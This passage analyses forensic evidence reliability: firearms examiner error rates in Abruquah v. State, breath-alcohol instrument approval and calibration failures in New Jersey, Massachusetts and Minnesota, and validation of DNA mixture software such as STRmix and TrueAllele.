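Error rates also varied widely among examiners. Five of the 218 made 20 of the 22 false identifications. Each examiner had ten comparisons involving different pistols, so those five were wrong in about 40% of theirs and the rest in about 0.1%. A defendant needs to know which kind of examiner is testifying, and can't learn that from the study's overall rate.

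### Abruquah v. State

In August 2012, police in Maryland found Ivan Aguirre-Herrera shot dead in the house he shared with Kobina Abruquah. They recovered a Taurus revolver that Abruquah said was his. At trial, McVeigh testified that four bullets and a fragment from the scene had at some point "been fired from" the revolver. The jury convicted Abruquah of murder.

On June 20, 2023, the Supreme Court of Maryland voted 4 to 3 to order a new trial. Chief Justice Fader wrote that an examiner may testify that the marks on bullets are consistent or inconsistent with those from a particular gun, but that the evidence did not support an unqualified statement that the bullets came from that gun.

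Fader considered the low false positive rates the best argument for admitting the testimony, but he doubted the rates were reliable. He relied heavily on a second Ames study, in which 173 examiners compared bullets and cartridge cases. They falsely identified only 0.7% of the non-matching bullet sets but called 65.3% inconclusive. The 0.7% would rise to 10.13% if just the inconclusive answers closest to an identification were counted as errors. When examiners saw the same non-matching bullets again, they chose the same category 65% of the time. When a different examiner saw those bullets, the two examiners chose the same category only 31% of the time.

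Those figures are low partly because there were three grades of inconclusive, and an examiner who moved from one to another counted as inconsistent. But they contrast sharply with the testimony of James Hamby, a firearms examiner for nearly 50 years, who said he had never known a second examiner to disagree with the first in actual casework. He also acknowledged that second examiners know the first one's conclusion. McVeigh knew of nobody in his laboratory who had ever failed a proficiency test. If second reviews and proficiency tests never find mistakes, their results are weak evidence that examiners make none.

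One of Fader's arguments is weaker. He thought it suspicious that examiners almost never answer "inconclusive" in closed-set studies but often do in the Ames studies. Every bullet in a closed-set study has a match, and in the first Ames study examiners were inconclusive about only 1% of the matching cartridge cases. Much of the difference could therefore come from the non-matching cartridge cases. The second Ames study supports him better, because examiners were inconclusive about 20.5% of matching bullets too.

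Other courts had already limited examiners' testimony. In *United States v. Medley* (2018), a federal judge in Maryland allowed McVeigh to say only that marks were consistent. In *Williams v. United States* (2019), the District of Columbia's highest local court held that an examiner may not testify without qualification that a specific gun fired a specific bullet. Courts that restricted examiners this much were still a minority in 2023.

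### Replies from examiners and the Justice Department

In a dissent, Justice Hotten argued that the trial judge had acted within her discretion under Maryland's version of the *Daubert* test. AFTE objected that the majority had overlooked foundational parts of the method, minimized the jury's role and given only vague guidance on what counts as "unqualified testimony". The objection about vagueness is fair, but the one about the jury is less persuasive, because jurors can't weigh an identification properly without a trustworthy error rate, which the majority found missing.

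The Justice Department has defended the existing research. In 2016 it asked PCAST to count another firearms study, in which 31 examiners sorted bullets and cartridge cases and made almost no false matches. PCAST interviewed the researchers but still considered only the first Ames study well designed. The department's research arm, the National Institute of Justice (NIJ), describes the 2011 fingerprint results as "highly reliable and tilted toward avoiding false incriminations". The false positive rate supports that description, but false exclusions can also hurt innocent people, because police may keep pursuing someone else if an examiner wrongly excludes the real culprit's print.

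Maryland courts have since had to decide how far examiners must qualify their conclusions. In August 2025, an appeals court allowed an examiner to testify that a single unknown gun "could not be excluded" as the source of ballistics evidence from two crime scenes (Mealey's, *Maryland Firearms Examiner's Testimony Is Admissible Under Abruquah, Court Says*, 2025). Jurors who hear only that phrase cannot know how likely it is that two different guns would have left equally similar marks.

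## How breath-alcohol instruments are approved, calibrated and checked

An average error rate for firearms examiners may not describe the examiner who testifies. Breath-alcohol instruments raise a similar problem, even though a manufacturer can build hundreds of units to one design. Officials can test the design once, but they still need to know that a particular unit was working when a driver blew into it.

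### From infrared light to a blood-alcohol figure

Most instruments that produce evidence for court measure alcohol with infrared light. Ethanol, the alcohol in drinks, absorbs certain infrared wavelengths, so the more of it the breath contains, the less light reaches a sensor at the far end of the chamber. The Beer–Lambert law gives the relationship:

log₁₀(I₀ / I) = ε × l × c

Here I₀ is the amount of light that reaches the sensor through clean air, I is the amount that reaches it through the breath, ε is how strongly ethanol absorbs that wavelength, l is the length of the light's path and c is the concentration of ethanol. Everything except c is known or measurable, so the instrument can calculate c. Acetone, which some people with diabetes exhale, absorbs some of the same wavelengths but in different proportions, so an instrument that compares several wavelengths can distinguish it from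 ethanol.

In a fuel cell, ethanol from the breath sample reacts at a platinum electrode and releases electrons, and the resulting current shows how much ethanol was in the sample. Some instruments, such as New Jersey's Alcotest 7110, use both a fuel cell and infrared measurement.

The mechanism of a breath-alcohol sensor is well understood, unlike that of a dog's nose. But manufacturers usually don't disclose the software that turns the sensor's signal into a printed number, and defendants in New Jersey and Minnesota have gone to court over it.

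American instruments report alcohol in grams per 210 liters of breath because one milliliter of blood is assumed to contain as much alcohol as 2,100 milliliters of breath, which makes 210 liters of breath equivalent to 100 milliliters of blood. The true ratio varies. *Reflections on variability in the blood–breath ratio of ethanol and its importance* (Jones and Cowan, 2020) reports ratios measured in 100 volunteers who had drunk whiskey and whose breath alcohol had begun to fall. The ratios averaged 2,382, with a standard deviation of 119, and ranged from 2,125 to 2,765.

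A driver's blood alcohol equals the reading multiplied by the driver's actual blood-to-breath ratio and divided by the assumed ratio of 2,100. A reading of .080 means a blood alcohol of .081 for the volunteer with the lowest ratio and .105 for the one with the highest, so the assumed ratio understates blood alcohol for all 100 volunteers.

The assumed blood-to-breath ratio of 2,100 may not favor a driver whose body is still absorbing alcohol, because the actual ratio tends to be lower then. If the actual ratio is 1,800, a reading of .080 means .069 in the blood, which is below the usual American limit of .08. Police seldom know whether a driver has finished absorbing the last drink. The ratio also fell when volunteers blew for longer, so an officer who urges a driver to keep blowing will tend to get a higher reading.

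Breath readings can correlate closely with blood alcohol and still be consistently too high or too low. *Comparison of Breath and Blood Alcohol Elimination Rates of Non‐Alcohol Dependent People* (Muuriaisniemi‐Skippari, Keski‐Säntti and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.988 in 91 Finnish drinkers, on a scale where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. An instrument that read 10% too high for everybody could have the same correlation.

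Many American laws avoid the problem by setting a limit for breath as well as for blood. If the offense is having .08 grams of alcohol in 210 liters of breath, the driver's own ratio of blood alcohol to breath alcohol doesn't matter. Justice Kagan did something similar for dogs when she judged them on detecting odor instead of drugs. In both cases, the detector looks more accurate because the legal standard matches what it senses.

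### What a place on the federal list means

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) publishes a list of models that have passed the tests set out in its *Highway Safety Programs; Model Specifications for Devices to Measure Breath Alcohol* (1993). The manufacturer delivers a unit and may check its calibration on arrival, but has no access to it during testing. Technicians take ten measurements per test, mostly of vapor from a heated alcohol solution. When the true value is .080, their average must be within .005 of it and their standard deviation must be below .0042. They also test the unit with acetone added, at different temperatures and voltages, and after shaking it.

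These limits allow some error near the legal limit. Suppose a unit reads .005 too high on average, with a standard deviation of .0042. If its random errors follow a bell curve, it will show .080 or more for about 12% of breaths that contain .070.

Testers don't have to compare a model's readings with blood-alcohol levels for it to get on the list. They may do so, using eight people who have been drinking, in place of one of the simulated-breath tests. If they do, a blood level of .100 must correspond to a breath reading between .080 and .100, so the model may read low at that level but not high.

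NHTSA's specifications for breath-alcohol instruments do not bind the states, and the agency has rarely updated its list of conforming devices in recent years. *Highway Safety Programs; Conforming Products List of Evidential Breath Alcohol Measurement Devices* (NHTSA, 2017) replaced a version from 2012 and still relied on the 1993 specifications.

A listed model may also run different software in different places. In *State v. Cassidy*, a New Jersey case about faulty calibration, a specialist from the manufacturer Draeger testified that the Alcotest's software "is highly customized for every customer". Federal testers evaluated versions of it in 1996, 2003 and 2006. Manufacturers must tell NHTSA about planned design changes, and the agency decides whether to test the model again.

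Another expert, who had worked for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, described three steps for controlling instruments used in law enforcement. Officials approve the model, verify each unit before use, and verify it again at intervals. The federal list covers only the first step, so a model's place on it is not evidence that a particular unit was working properly on a given night unless someone has also carried out and recorded the later checks.

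State approval can screen out models that don't suit local conditions. Oklahoma law requires an instrument to be on the federal list, and the Oklahoma Board of Tests' *Evaluation of evidential breath alcohol testing instruments* describes further tests of three models, including tests for radio interference and alcohol in the surrounding air. The New Mexico Department of Health's *List of Approved Breath & Blood Alcohol Testing or Collection Devices* (2026) approves only one breath instrument, along with the simulators and reference gases for checking it. Using a single model simplifies training, but any design flaw the state misses will affect every test.

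### Calibrating each unit

Calibration finds units that have drifted. In New Jersey, a state police coordinator visits each Alcotest at least every six months with bottles of water that contain known amounts of alcohol. The coordinator heats the solutions to 34°C, roughly the temperature of breath, in simulators, which are glass jars with built-in heaters. By Henry's law, a fixed proportion of the alcohol escapes into the air above the liquid at a given temperature, so the coordinator can produce vapor of known strength. The instrument adjusts itself to read one vapor as .10, and the coordinator then tests it at .04, .08 and .16.

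Calibration only works if the solution is at the right temperature. If it is too cold, the vapor contains less alcohol than labeled. Calibration then sets the instrument to read that weaker vapor as .10, so its later readings of drivers' breath are too high. Andreas Stolz, the defense expert in *Cassidy*, testified that an undetected error of one degree would shift readings by 7%. The court gave the example of a .075 breath sample that reads .082, but a 7% error would give .080, which still reaches the limit.

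New Jersey's procedure required a thermometer traceable to NIST, meaning that an unbroken chain of comparisons, each with a known uncertainty, connects the thermometer to the national standard. Without traceability, calibration can make an instrument agree perfectly with a faulty reference.

The simulators can also cause problems because they lose alcohol with use. In *Response to Authors' response* (Olson, 2026), a consultant disputes researchers' assumption that other approved simulators would behave like the one they had tested. The objection is sound because a good result for one model is weak evidence about another.

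States also certify the operators. The Massachusetts State Police *Breath Test Operator's Manual* (2026) requires operators to take a class, pass a written exam and complete a successful practice test on the instrument. These requirements screen out officers who don't know the procedure, but they don't prevent trained officers from skipping a step.

### Checks during a single test

The last layer of checks takes place while the driver is at the police station. The steps vary by state and country, but these four are typical:

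| Step | Error it can catch | Error it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Wait and watch the driver, often for 15 minutes | Alcohol left in the mouth by a recent drink or a burp | A burp the officer doesn't notice |
| Run clean air through the instrument (an air blank) | Alcohol in the room or left over from an earlier test | Wrong readings at higher concentrations |
| Measure a control sample of known strength | Drift since the last calibration | A wrong value for the sample's strength |
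| Take two breaths and compare them | A fluke in one breath | Any error that affects both breaths equally |

In the Finnish study, the two breaths were three minutes apart and had to agree within 12% and within 0.04 milligrams per liter, which is about .008 in American units. Requiring two breaths greatly reduces random error. The hypothetical unit that read .005 too high would show at least .080 for about 12% of breaths that contained .070. If the random errors in two breaths are independent, both readings would reach .080 only about 1.4% of the time. But the readings would still average .005 too high, however many breaths were taken.

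A control sample might reveal that an instrument is reading incorrectly, because the sample's alcohol concentration doesn't depend on the instrument. It can't reveal that a driver has an unusual blood–breath ratio, though, since it involves no blood.

### How paperwork becomes proof

Courts and legislatures make these checks conditions for using a reading at trial. In *Romano v. Kimmelman* (1984), New Jersey's highest court accepted the science behind the older Breathalyzer, so prosecutors no longer had to prove it in each case. They still had to show by clear and convincing evidence that the equipment was in proper order, the operator was qualified and the test was done correctly. Since *State v. Chun* (2008), they have also had to provide the Alcotest's latest calibration report, the coordinator's credentials and documents about the control solution.

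Massachusetts law requires a certified operator and a certified infrared instrument, and says that a breath result "shall be admissible". The state's testing office usually sent its certification records to court with an affidavit, so none of its scientists had to testify.

Under some statutes, a high enough reading, once admitted, creates a presumption that lets jurors infer the driver was impaired, unless other evidence persuades them otherwise. Under a per se law, such as the one in Massachusetts, driving with a blood-alcohol level of .08 or more is itself the offense, however well the person drove. A conviction can then depend almost entirely on one reading and the certificates supporting it.

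### The skipped thermometer check in New Jersey

In September 2016, New Jersey prosecutors charged Marc Dennis, a state police coordinator, with falsely certifying that he had calibrated three Alcotests properly. They alleged he had skipped the thermometer check. Over more than seven years, Dennis had calibrated instruments in five counties, and police had used them to test 20,667 people.

One of those people was Eileen Cassidy, who had pleaded guilty to drunk driving based solely on her reading, eleven days before Dennis was charged. Her instrument wasn't one of the three named in the charges, but Dennis had calibrated it. In *State v. Eileen Cassidy* (2018), the New Jersey Supreme Court had to decide whether readings were reliable if a coordinator had calibrated the instrument without using the thermometer.

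The state argued that two temperature probes made by Draeger would also reveal a bad calibration, and that ten things would have to go wrong at once for the error to go unnoticed. Joseph Lisa, the retired judge who heard the evidence, found that three small faults could be enough, if a simulator was slightly off temperature and both probes were wrong by about the same amount. He thought this would be uncommon but plausible, and the state had not calculated how likely it was.

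Thomas Brettell, who designed the procedure, included the thermometer because it didn't come from Draeger. A mistake at Draeger's laboratory could affect all of its equipment, so ten checks that rely on that laboratory may protect drivers less than two independent ones.

The New Jersey Supreme Court unanimously ruled that readings from instruments calibrated without a traceable thermometer were inadmissible, and it vacated Cassidy's conviction. More than 13,000 of the 20,667 cases had ended in findings of guilt (New Jersey Supreme Court, 2019).

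Every measurement has some uncertainty, and Stolz complained that its size was unknown for Cassidy's reading. Nobody had shown that the reading was wrong. In *Florida v. Harris*, the U.S. Supreme Court let strong evidence on one point make up for a gap on another, but the New Jersey justices didn't let the probes make up for the missing thermometer check. The stricter approach makes sense because a breath reading may be the only evidence for a conviction, while a dog's alert merely justifies a search.

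Better records might have kept many of the results admissible. The paperwork had a space for the thermometer's serial number, but the procedure evidently did not require coordinators to write down the temperature. In Cassidy's case, both sides agreed that nobody could confirm whether Dennis had done the check. The justices recommended that coordinators record the temperature by hand.

### Missing worksheets in Massachusetts

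The Massachusetts Office of Alcohol Testing hid its calibration problems. According to the state Supreme Judicial Court's decision in *Commonwealth v. Hallinan* (2023), the office began using the Alcotest 9510 in June 2011 but had no written calibration procedure until September 2014. Staff passed on the method by "word of mouth around the lab".

In February 2017, the judge in the consolidated case *Ananias* found that the instrument could give reliable results, but that calibrations done before there was a written procedure were presumptively unreliable. Prosecutors could still try to prove that a particular unit had been calibrated properly, so scientists from the office began to testify. At one hearing, in August 2017, a judge found that the office had failed to disclose worksheets showing failed calibrations.

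The office had given the *Ananias* court 1,976 worksheets, of which only 11 were incomplete and indicated a failure. It had intentionally withheld another 432 that recorded failures. The failure rate was about 0.6% on the disclosed worksheets and 18% (443 of 2,408) when the withheld ones were included.

Before September 2014, staff who saw an instrument fail would let it rest and try again, and sent it for repair only after a second failure. The head of the office, Melissa O'Meara, argued that the failed attempts were irrelevant because no driver took a test on an instrument until it had passed. But a unit that fails half of its attempts would pass within two tries 75% of the time, so a defendant needs to know about the first failure to judge how reliable the instrument was.

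The *Ananias* judge extended the exclusion of results to April 18, 2019, by which time the office had met the court's conditions, including an application for outside accreditation. In *Hallinan*, the court then ruled that about 27,000 defendants no longer had to prove serious government misconduct in their own cases, and that prosecutors could not use the breath results at any new trial.

Lindsay Hallinan had tested at .23, nearly three times the limit, and had failed roadside sobriety tests. She was allowed to withdraw her admission because her lawyer had called the case unwinnable because of the breath result. Other defendants must also show that the misconduct affected their decision to plead. The defendant in the Massachusetts Appeals Court case *Commonwealth v. Amber Ivy* (2024) failed to show this. *SJC* (2025), a legal news report, describes a later ruling by the same court that a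 judge must hold an evidentiary hearing before letting such a defendant withdraw a plea.

### Wrong gas values in Minnesota

Minnesota had a problem with its control samples in 2025. Each of its roughly 220 DataMaster instruments contains a cylinder of gas with a known alcohol concentration and measures the gas during every test. Whoever installs a new cylinder must enter its concentration. If that number is wrong, the instrument compares its measurement with the wrong value and might pass the check even if it has drifted.

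In MPR News' *Attorney who flagged faulty breathalyzers* (2025), a defense lawyer said the record for his client's instrument showed a cylinder change just before the test, but the officer's body-camera video showed that the officer hadn't changed it. He said Minnesota's state laboratory then confirmed that 73 tests were invalid. In October, the state suspended all its DataMasters for inspection. KVRR's *DWI results in question found to be accurate in Minnesota* (2025) reports nearly 450 affected cases.

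Drew Evans, head of Minnesota's Bureau of Criminal Apprehension, said the instruments were reliable and blamed human error. Even if he is right, a driver needs the whole process to work, including what people type. More than 4,700 officers had been trained to run the tests, but the training had not prevented the mistakes. The bureau's *BCA orders immediate statewide inspection* announced that only bureau staff would replace cylinders from then on.

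On October 31, the Minnesota Bureau of Criminal Apprehension's *BCA verifies results of DWI tests in question, finds they are accurate* (2025) reported that scientists had recalculated the affected tests with the correct gas values and found the results accurate. New Jersey could not have corrected its results this way because it had no temperatures to recalculate from. But a recalculation is reliable only if the record of which cylinder was in the instrument is correct. In the defense lawyer's case, that record was wrong, and only body-camera footage revealed the error.

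## How probabilistic genotyping software is validated

Programs that analyze DNA mixtures are harder to check than breath instruments, which a technician can test with a gas that contains a known amount of alcohol. A laboratory can mix DNA from known donors and see whether the program distinguishes them from people whose DNA is not in the mixture, but there is no known correct likelihood ratio to compare with the program's result.

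### Why mixtures are hard to read

Forensic laboratories examine places on the chromosomes, called loci, where a short piece of DNA repeats a number of times that varies from person to person. Each variant is called an allele and is named after its number of repeats. A person inherits one allele from each parent, so has at most two at any locus. The laboratory copies the DNA millions of times and measures the copies, producing a chart of peaks. A peak's position identifies the allele, and its height roughly indicates how much of that allele was in the sample.

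When a sample contains plenty of DNA from one person, an analyst can read the alleles from the peaks on a chart. A sample from a gun that several people have touched is harder to interpret. In *United States v. Gissantaner*, Judge Sutton (2021) gives the example of five alleles at one locus, which could come from three people or four. If a person left only a few cells, some of their alleles may not appear (dropout). Stray DNA can add an allele (drop-in), and the copying process creates small false peaks beside the real ones (stutter).

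Analysts used to simplify the chart by ignoring peaks below a set height and treating all the others alike. Probabilistic genotyping programs also use the heights of the peaks. The two programs that appear most often in the American cases below are STRmix, from a government institute in New Zealand, and TrueAllele, from the Pittsburgh company Cybergenetics.

### From peaks to a likelihood ratio

The programs differ in detail but follow roughly the same steps:

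1. An analyst estimates from the peaks how many people contributed.
2. The program tries out a genotype (a pair of alleles) for each contributor at each locus, along with the amount of DNA each person left and how degraded it was.
3. It calculates what peaks that combination should produce, and how probable the measured peaks would be if the combination were correct.
4. It repeats this for many combinations. There are too many to try them all, so it samples them at random, using a method called Markov chain Monte Carlo. It keeps making small changes to the current combination, accepting those that explain the peaks better and occasionally one that explains them worse. The share of time it spends on a genotype is an estimate of that genotype's probability.
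5. It compares these probabilities with the suspect's genotype, calculates a likelihood ratio for each locus and multiplies the ratios together.

*TrueAllele Casework on Virginia DNA Mixture Evidence* (Perlin, Dormer and colleagues, 2014) gives an example from a two-person mixture at a locus called Penta E. Alleles 7 and 14 have peaks about 600 units high, and alleles 10 and 12 have peaks about 300 high. The obvious explanation is that one person has alleles 7 and 14, and the other, who left half as much DNA, has 10 and 12. The table lists the possible allele pairs for this second person, omitting those that fit too badly to matter. The fit column shows how well each pair explains the peaks, on a relative scale.

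| Alleles | Share of population | Fit | Share × fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 12 | 2.7% | 986 | 26.62 |
| 12, 12 | 2.9% | 8 | 0.23 |
| 7, 12 | 7.1% | 2 | 0.14 |
| 7, 10 | 3.3% | 2 | 0.07 |
| 12, 14 | 1.6% | 1 | 0.02 |
| 10, 10 | 0.6% | 1 | 0.01 |

The last column adds up to 27.1, the average fit for a person picked at random. If the suspect has alleles 10 and 12, his fit is 986, and the likelihood ratio is 986 / 27.1, or about 36. (The published figure is 37. The difference comes from rounding in the table.) For a suspect with two copies of allele 12, the ratio is 8 / 27.1, or 0.3, which is evidence that he did not contribute.

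The ratio for a suspect with alleles 10 and 12 cannot exceed 37 at this locus, because even if the peaks establish that the second person has that pair, one person in 37 has it. The older method ignores the peak heights, treats all ten pairs that the four alleles can form as equally good explanations, and gives a ratio of only 4.

TrueAllele's ratio for this mixture, multiplied over 15 loci, was about 21 quadrillion, compared with 11 million for the older method. TrueAllele's average factor per locus was about 12. Errors multiply too, so if each factor were 20% too high, the final ratio would be about 15 times too high. Because the software uses random sampling, two runs on the same data give different answers, which typically differed by a factor of about two in the Virginia study.

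### What the ratio leaves open

In a murder case, New York's highest court made the common mistake of reading a likelihood ratio as the odds that a hypothesis is true. Chief Judge DiFiore (2022), in *People v Wakefield*, wrote that it was "5.88 billion times more probable that defendant was a contributor" than an unrelated Black person. The program had calculated that the peaks in the DNA data were 5.88 billion times more probable if John Wakefield had contributed than if an unrelated Black person had.

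Even if the DNA is the suspect's, the ratio doesn't show how it got there. Daniel Gissantaner, whose felony conviction barred him from having a gun, lived in a house where police found a pistol in a chest belonging to his roommate. STRmix gave a ratio of 49 million in favor of Gissantaner having contributed to the DNA on the pistol, but his supposed share was eight or nine cells. Sutton suggested that Gissantaner could have shaken hands with the roommate, who then touched the gun. Wakefield's own expert accepted that Wakefield's DNA was on the victim's collar and on the cord used to strangle the victim, but said that it might have got there indirectly.

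### A test that needs no correct answer

Two methods give likelihood ratios of 4 and 37 at the Penta E locus. Both ratios are defensible because one method uses less of the data than the other. A tester therefore can't mark either one wrong, but can check whether large ratios turn up too often for people who contributed no DNA to the sample.

If a program's ratios are correct, a non-contributor should receive a ratio of k or more at most one time in k. The proof is short. Any result with a ratio of at least k is at least k times as probable for a contributor as for a non-contributor. For a contributor, the combined probability of all such results can't exceed 1, so for a non-contributor it can't exceed 1/k:

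P(ratio ≥ k, non-contributor) ≤ P(ratio ≥ k, contributor) / k ≤ 1/k

A program that gives one non-contributor in 50 a likelihood ratio above 1,000 is badly calibrated, and its ratios overstate the evidence. Testers also need to check that real contributors get high ratios, because a program that gave everybody a ratio of 1 would pass a test on non-contributors alone.

The larger difficulty is the number of comparisons needed to check a likelihood ratio in the billions. Bright, Richards and colleagues, in *Internal validation of STRmix™* (2018), expect about one in 10,000 non-contributors to produce a ratio of 10,000 or more. By the rule of three, even 10,000 comparisons with no high ratio show only that high ratios occur less than about once in 3,300 comparisons. Confirming a rate below one in a billion would take about three billion comparisons with no high ratio.

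A computer can simulate billions of strangers, but it generates them all from the same tables of allele frequencies. If those tables are wrong for the population in question, simulating more strangers won't reveal the error. Comparing more strangers with one mixture also doesn't show how the program would perform on a different mixture.

### Twenty million strangers

In 2016 PCAST accepted that probabilistic genotyping software worked on three-person mixtures if the person in question had contributed at least 20% of the DNA. Few studies had tested larger mixtures, and those often used DNA from only a few sets of people, sometimes just one.

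Bright and colleagues, who include STRmix's developers, set out to fill that gap. Thirty-one laboratories sent them 2,825 mixtures of DNA from three to six known people. The developers' institute ran the analyses but did not choose the mixtures. It calculated ratios for the real contributors and for 10,000 simulated strangers per mixture, about 20 million false comparisons by the paper's count. The results are well within the limit:

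| Ratio | Most a calibrated program should give to strangers | Number found |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 or more | 2,000 | 20 |
| 100,000 or more | 200 | 4 |
| 500,000 or more | 40 | 1 |

The highest likelihood ratio for a stranger was 505,924, which is good evidence that STRmix does not routinely give strangers high ratios. The rule of three would put the rate of higher ratios below about 1 in 7 million if the comparisons were independent, but they were not fully so, because each mixture was compared with thousands of strangers.

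The average ratio for strangers also shows how far the test is from checking ratios in the billions. In theory, it should be about 1, because a few enormous values offset a great many zeros. The actual average was 0.12. Bright and colleagues explain that the genotypes that would have produced the highest ratios never came up, even in 20 million tries.

The study also provides much stronger evidence for small mixtures than for large ones. The laboratories judged that 1,591 of the mixtures, from 205 combinations of people, had three contributors. They judged that only 98, from 14 combinations, had five. One laboratory submitted 65 six-person mixtures, but analysts judged that each had fewer contributors, so the study never tested the program on the assumption of six. The study goes well beyond PCAST's 20% limit, because about 70% of the apparent three-person mixtures and all of the apparent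 five-person mixtures included a contributor below that limit.

The researchers corrected human errors, such as a laboratory sending the wrong person's reference profile, before calculating the final results. That makes sense in a study of software, but a defendant also needs to know how often laboratories make such mistakes in casework, where there is no known right answer to reveal them.

The FBI has published its own validation of STRmix, which used 277 DNA mixtures from two to five people. In a press release, *FBI Validates STRmix™ for use on up to Five-Person Mixtures*, John Buckleton, one of the program's developers, says this work largely meets PCAST's requirements.

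### TrueAllele in Virginia

Perlin, who founded Cybergenetics, and his colleagues used evidence from 72 real criminal cases. In each of the 101 comparisons where TrueAllele had matched someone to a mixture, they replaced that person's genotype with 10,000 random ones from each of three ethnic groups. Of the resulting 3.03 million comparisons, 133 gave a likelihood ratio above 1, a rate of about 0.004%. The highest ratio was about 6,000.

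This is a reassuring test of false positives, though it omits ten comparisons in which TrueAllele had found no match. It is a much weaker test of whether the matches were right, because nobody knew independently who had contributed to the crime samples. Perlin and colleagues reasoned that they could safely treat the program's matches as correct because it so rarely matched strangers. Most of the matches may well be correct, but this reasoning assumes part of what a validation study should establish.

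Their measure of accuracy is also odd. They expected a varied set of mixtures to produce ratios spread evenly from weak to strong on a logarithmic scale, and found that TrueAllele's ratios were spread this way. But the ratios would still have been evenly spread if the program had wrongly multiplied every exponent by one and a half, turning a million into a billion.

Perlin's group has also published studies with laboratory mixtures, where the contributors are known. By the time of a federal appeal in 2026, prosecutors could cite 42 validation studies of TrueAllele. Judge Bove (2026) wrote in *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson* that eight had gone through peer review and that Perlin had helped write seven of those.

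### NIST's review

In June 2021, NIST, the federal measurement agency, published *DNA Mixture Interpretation*, a draft review of the field by Butler, Iyer and colleagues. It started from the premise that every method has limits that users have to understand. The draft found too little public data for an independent assessment of the programs. It also expressed concern that laboratories lacked "established and accepted criteria" for complex mixtures with little DNA.

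NIST received 63 sets of comments, almost 450 pages in all, and considered newer studies before it published the final version in December 2024. Bove compared the two versions and found that the final one dropped the concern about missing criteria but kept the complaint about missing public data.

Supporters of STRmix had answered NIST's draft with more testing. Kalafut (2022), who co-authored the 31-laboratory study, presented a project he called a direct response to NIST. It used eight laboratories' settings and 115 mixtures to produce 6,120 STRmix analyses and more than 61 million likelihood ratios. Such a project can show whether laboratories get similar results from the same sample, which matters if they are to share work. It would answer NIST's complaint only if outsiders could obtain and check the peaks and ratios.

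### One sample, two answers

Two programs can both do well in validation studies and still differ widely on the strength of the evidence in a case. Thompson (2023), in *Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA*, examined a federal prosecution in which STRmix and TrueAllele had analyzed the same item. Both results favored the hypothesis that the defendant had not contributed DNA to it, STRmix by a factor of 24 and TrueAllele by a factor of between 1.2 million and 16.7 million, depending on the reference population.

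The defendant was a California man accused of drug possession. His lawyer had asked for the DNA tests, and the prosecutor retained Thompson. Cybergenetics replied in *TrueAllele solves uninterpretable DNA in mother and daughter double homicide* (2023) that both programs were right. It said that STRmix had used only about 10% of the peak data, and that STRmix gave results more favorable to the defendant when it received more of the data.

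This explanation is plausible, because a program with more information should usually give a more extreme ratio. At Penta E, for example, TrueAllele gave 37 where the older method gave 4. But the faintest peaks are also the hardest to distinguish from noise. If TrueAllele's model of noise is slightly wrong, using those peaks could make its answer more extreme without making it more accurate. Comparing the two programs' answers can't show whether this has happened.

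Thompson also suggested that analysts vary the height below which they ignore peaks and see how the ratio changes. Critics object that the ratios don't show which height is right, because that depends on whether the extra peaks are reliable data. They have a point, but a jury might still want to know that the ratio depends heavily on the height chosen.

Thompson concluded that these programs rest on "a lattice of contestable assumptions". He recommended testing the programs on samples that come from known people and closely resemble the evidence. In this case, both programs would have to analyze mixtures with equally faint peaks.

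### Was the sample within the tested range?

Following Thompson's recommendation, judges can ask whether testers have tried the program on samples like the one in the case. They need to know this because a program may work well on a mixture of blood from three people but badly on a few skin cells from five.

In *Gissantaner*, the program STRmix attributed 68% of the DNA to one person, 25% to another and 7%, about 49 picograms (trillionths of a gram), to a third. The trial judge excluded the result. According to Duke Law's announcement of a brief by scholars of forensic evidence (2020), she focused on the Michigan State Police laboratory's failure to validate the program for a sample this complex.

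The Sixth Circuit reversed the trial judge in 2021. Judge Sutton cited the studies by the FBI and the 31 laboratories, and a laboratory mixture in which the smallest contributor had left 3.2% of the DNA, or 32 picograms. By those measures Gissantaner's sample was within the tested range, though the smallest contributor's share was far below PCAST's 20% threshold. The Michigan laboratory had not supplied the likelihood ratios or false positive rates from its tests on similar mixtures. Sutton left that omission for cross-examination, and noted that the trial judge had declined the government's offer of more data.

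The gap matters more than he allowed, because testing the program on a 3.2% contributor is no evidence that it performed well. The published studies are better support because their results are available. A ratio of 49 million is nearly a hundred times the highest false ratio in the 31-laboratory study, so an unrelated stranger would be very unlikely to get a ratio that high by chance if Michigan's process worked as well as those laboratories' did.

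A program can be accurate enough to show that somebody left very little DNA and still be unreliable at identifying that person. The judge was therefore consistent in trusting STRmix's estimate of 7% while doubting the program on 7% samples, though Sutton found this puzzling.

The New York State Police had tested TrueAllele, the program used in *Wakefield*, on mixtures of DNA from up to four people, and validation studies had found accurate results with as little as 15.6 picograms of DNA. Most of the samples in Wakefield's case were simpler, with two contributors, one of them the victim, so DiFiore saw no need to decide how well the program handles harder mixtures.

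The state laboratory could use only four of 15 loci in the DNA from the back of the victim's collar, and calculated that about one unrelated person in 1,088 would be included as a possible contributor. TrueAllele calculated a likelihood ratio of 170 quintillion. The validation tests supported using the program on such a sample, but none could check a ratio that large.

Judge Rivera, who agreed only with the result, also objected that only one of Perlin's published studies identified the version of TrueAllele it used, and that his company had not kept the earlier versions. A tested range applies to the version tested, and a later change to the code could narrow it.

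New York judges have since used *Wakefield* as a standard. In February 2025, Judge Kim, in *The People of the State of New York against Edward Holley*, considered two mixtures of DNA from at least three people, one of 625 picograms and the other of 210. The judge found that the earlier studies covered both, since they had included mixtures from up to four people and amounts down to 15.6 picograms. But the amount each person left is more useful than the total, because someone who left 5% of a 210-picogram mixture would have left only about 10 picograms.

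The number of contributors can also be uncertain. *People v Chartelain* (Gopee, 2025) concerned a gun that police had swabbed in three places. New York City's laboratory judged that two of the swabs held DNA from five or more people, so its policy did not allow it to interpret them. It counted three people on the other swab, and STRmix gave a likelihood ratio of 1.15 million in favor of Marvin Chartelain being one of them. The defense argued that this swab might also have had five contributors. It cited the laboratory's own tests, in which analysts miscounted about 17% of three-person mixtures and 87% of five-person ones. It also said that 17.5% of the five-person mixtures had looked like three-person ones.

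If the swab was equally likely beforehand to hold DNA from three people or five, those figures give a rough estimate of 17% for the chance that an apparent three-person mixture really came from five people. If the other two swabs make five twice as likely as three, the chance rises to about 30%.

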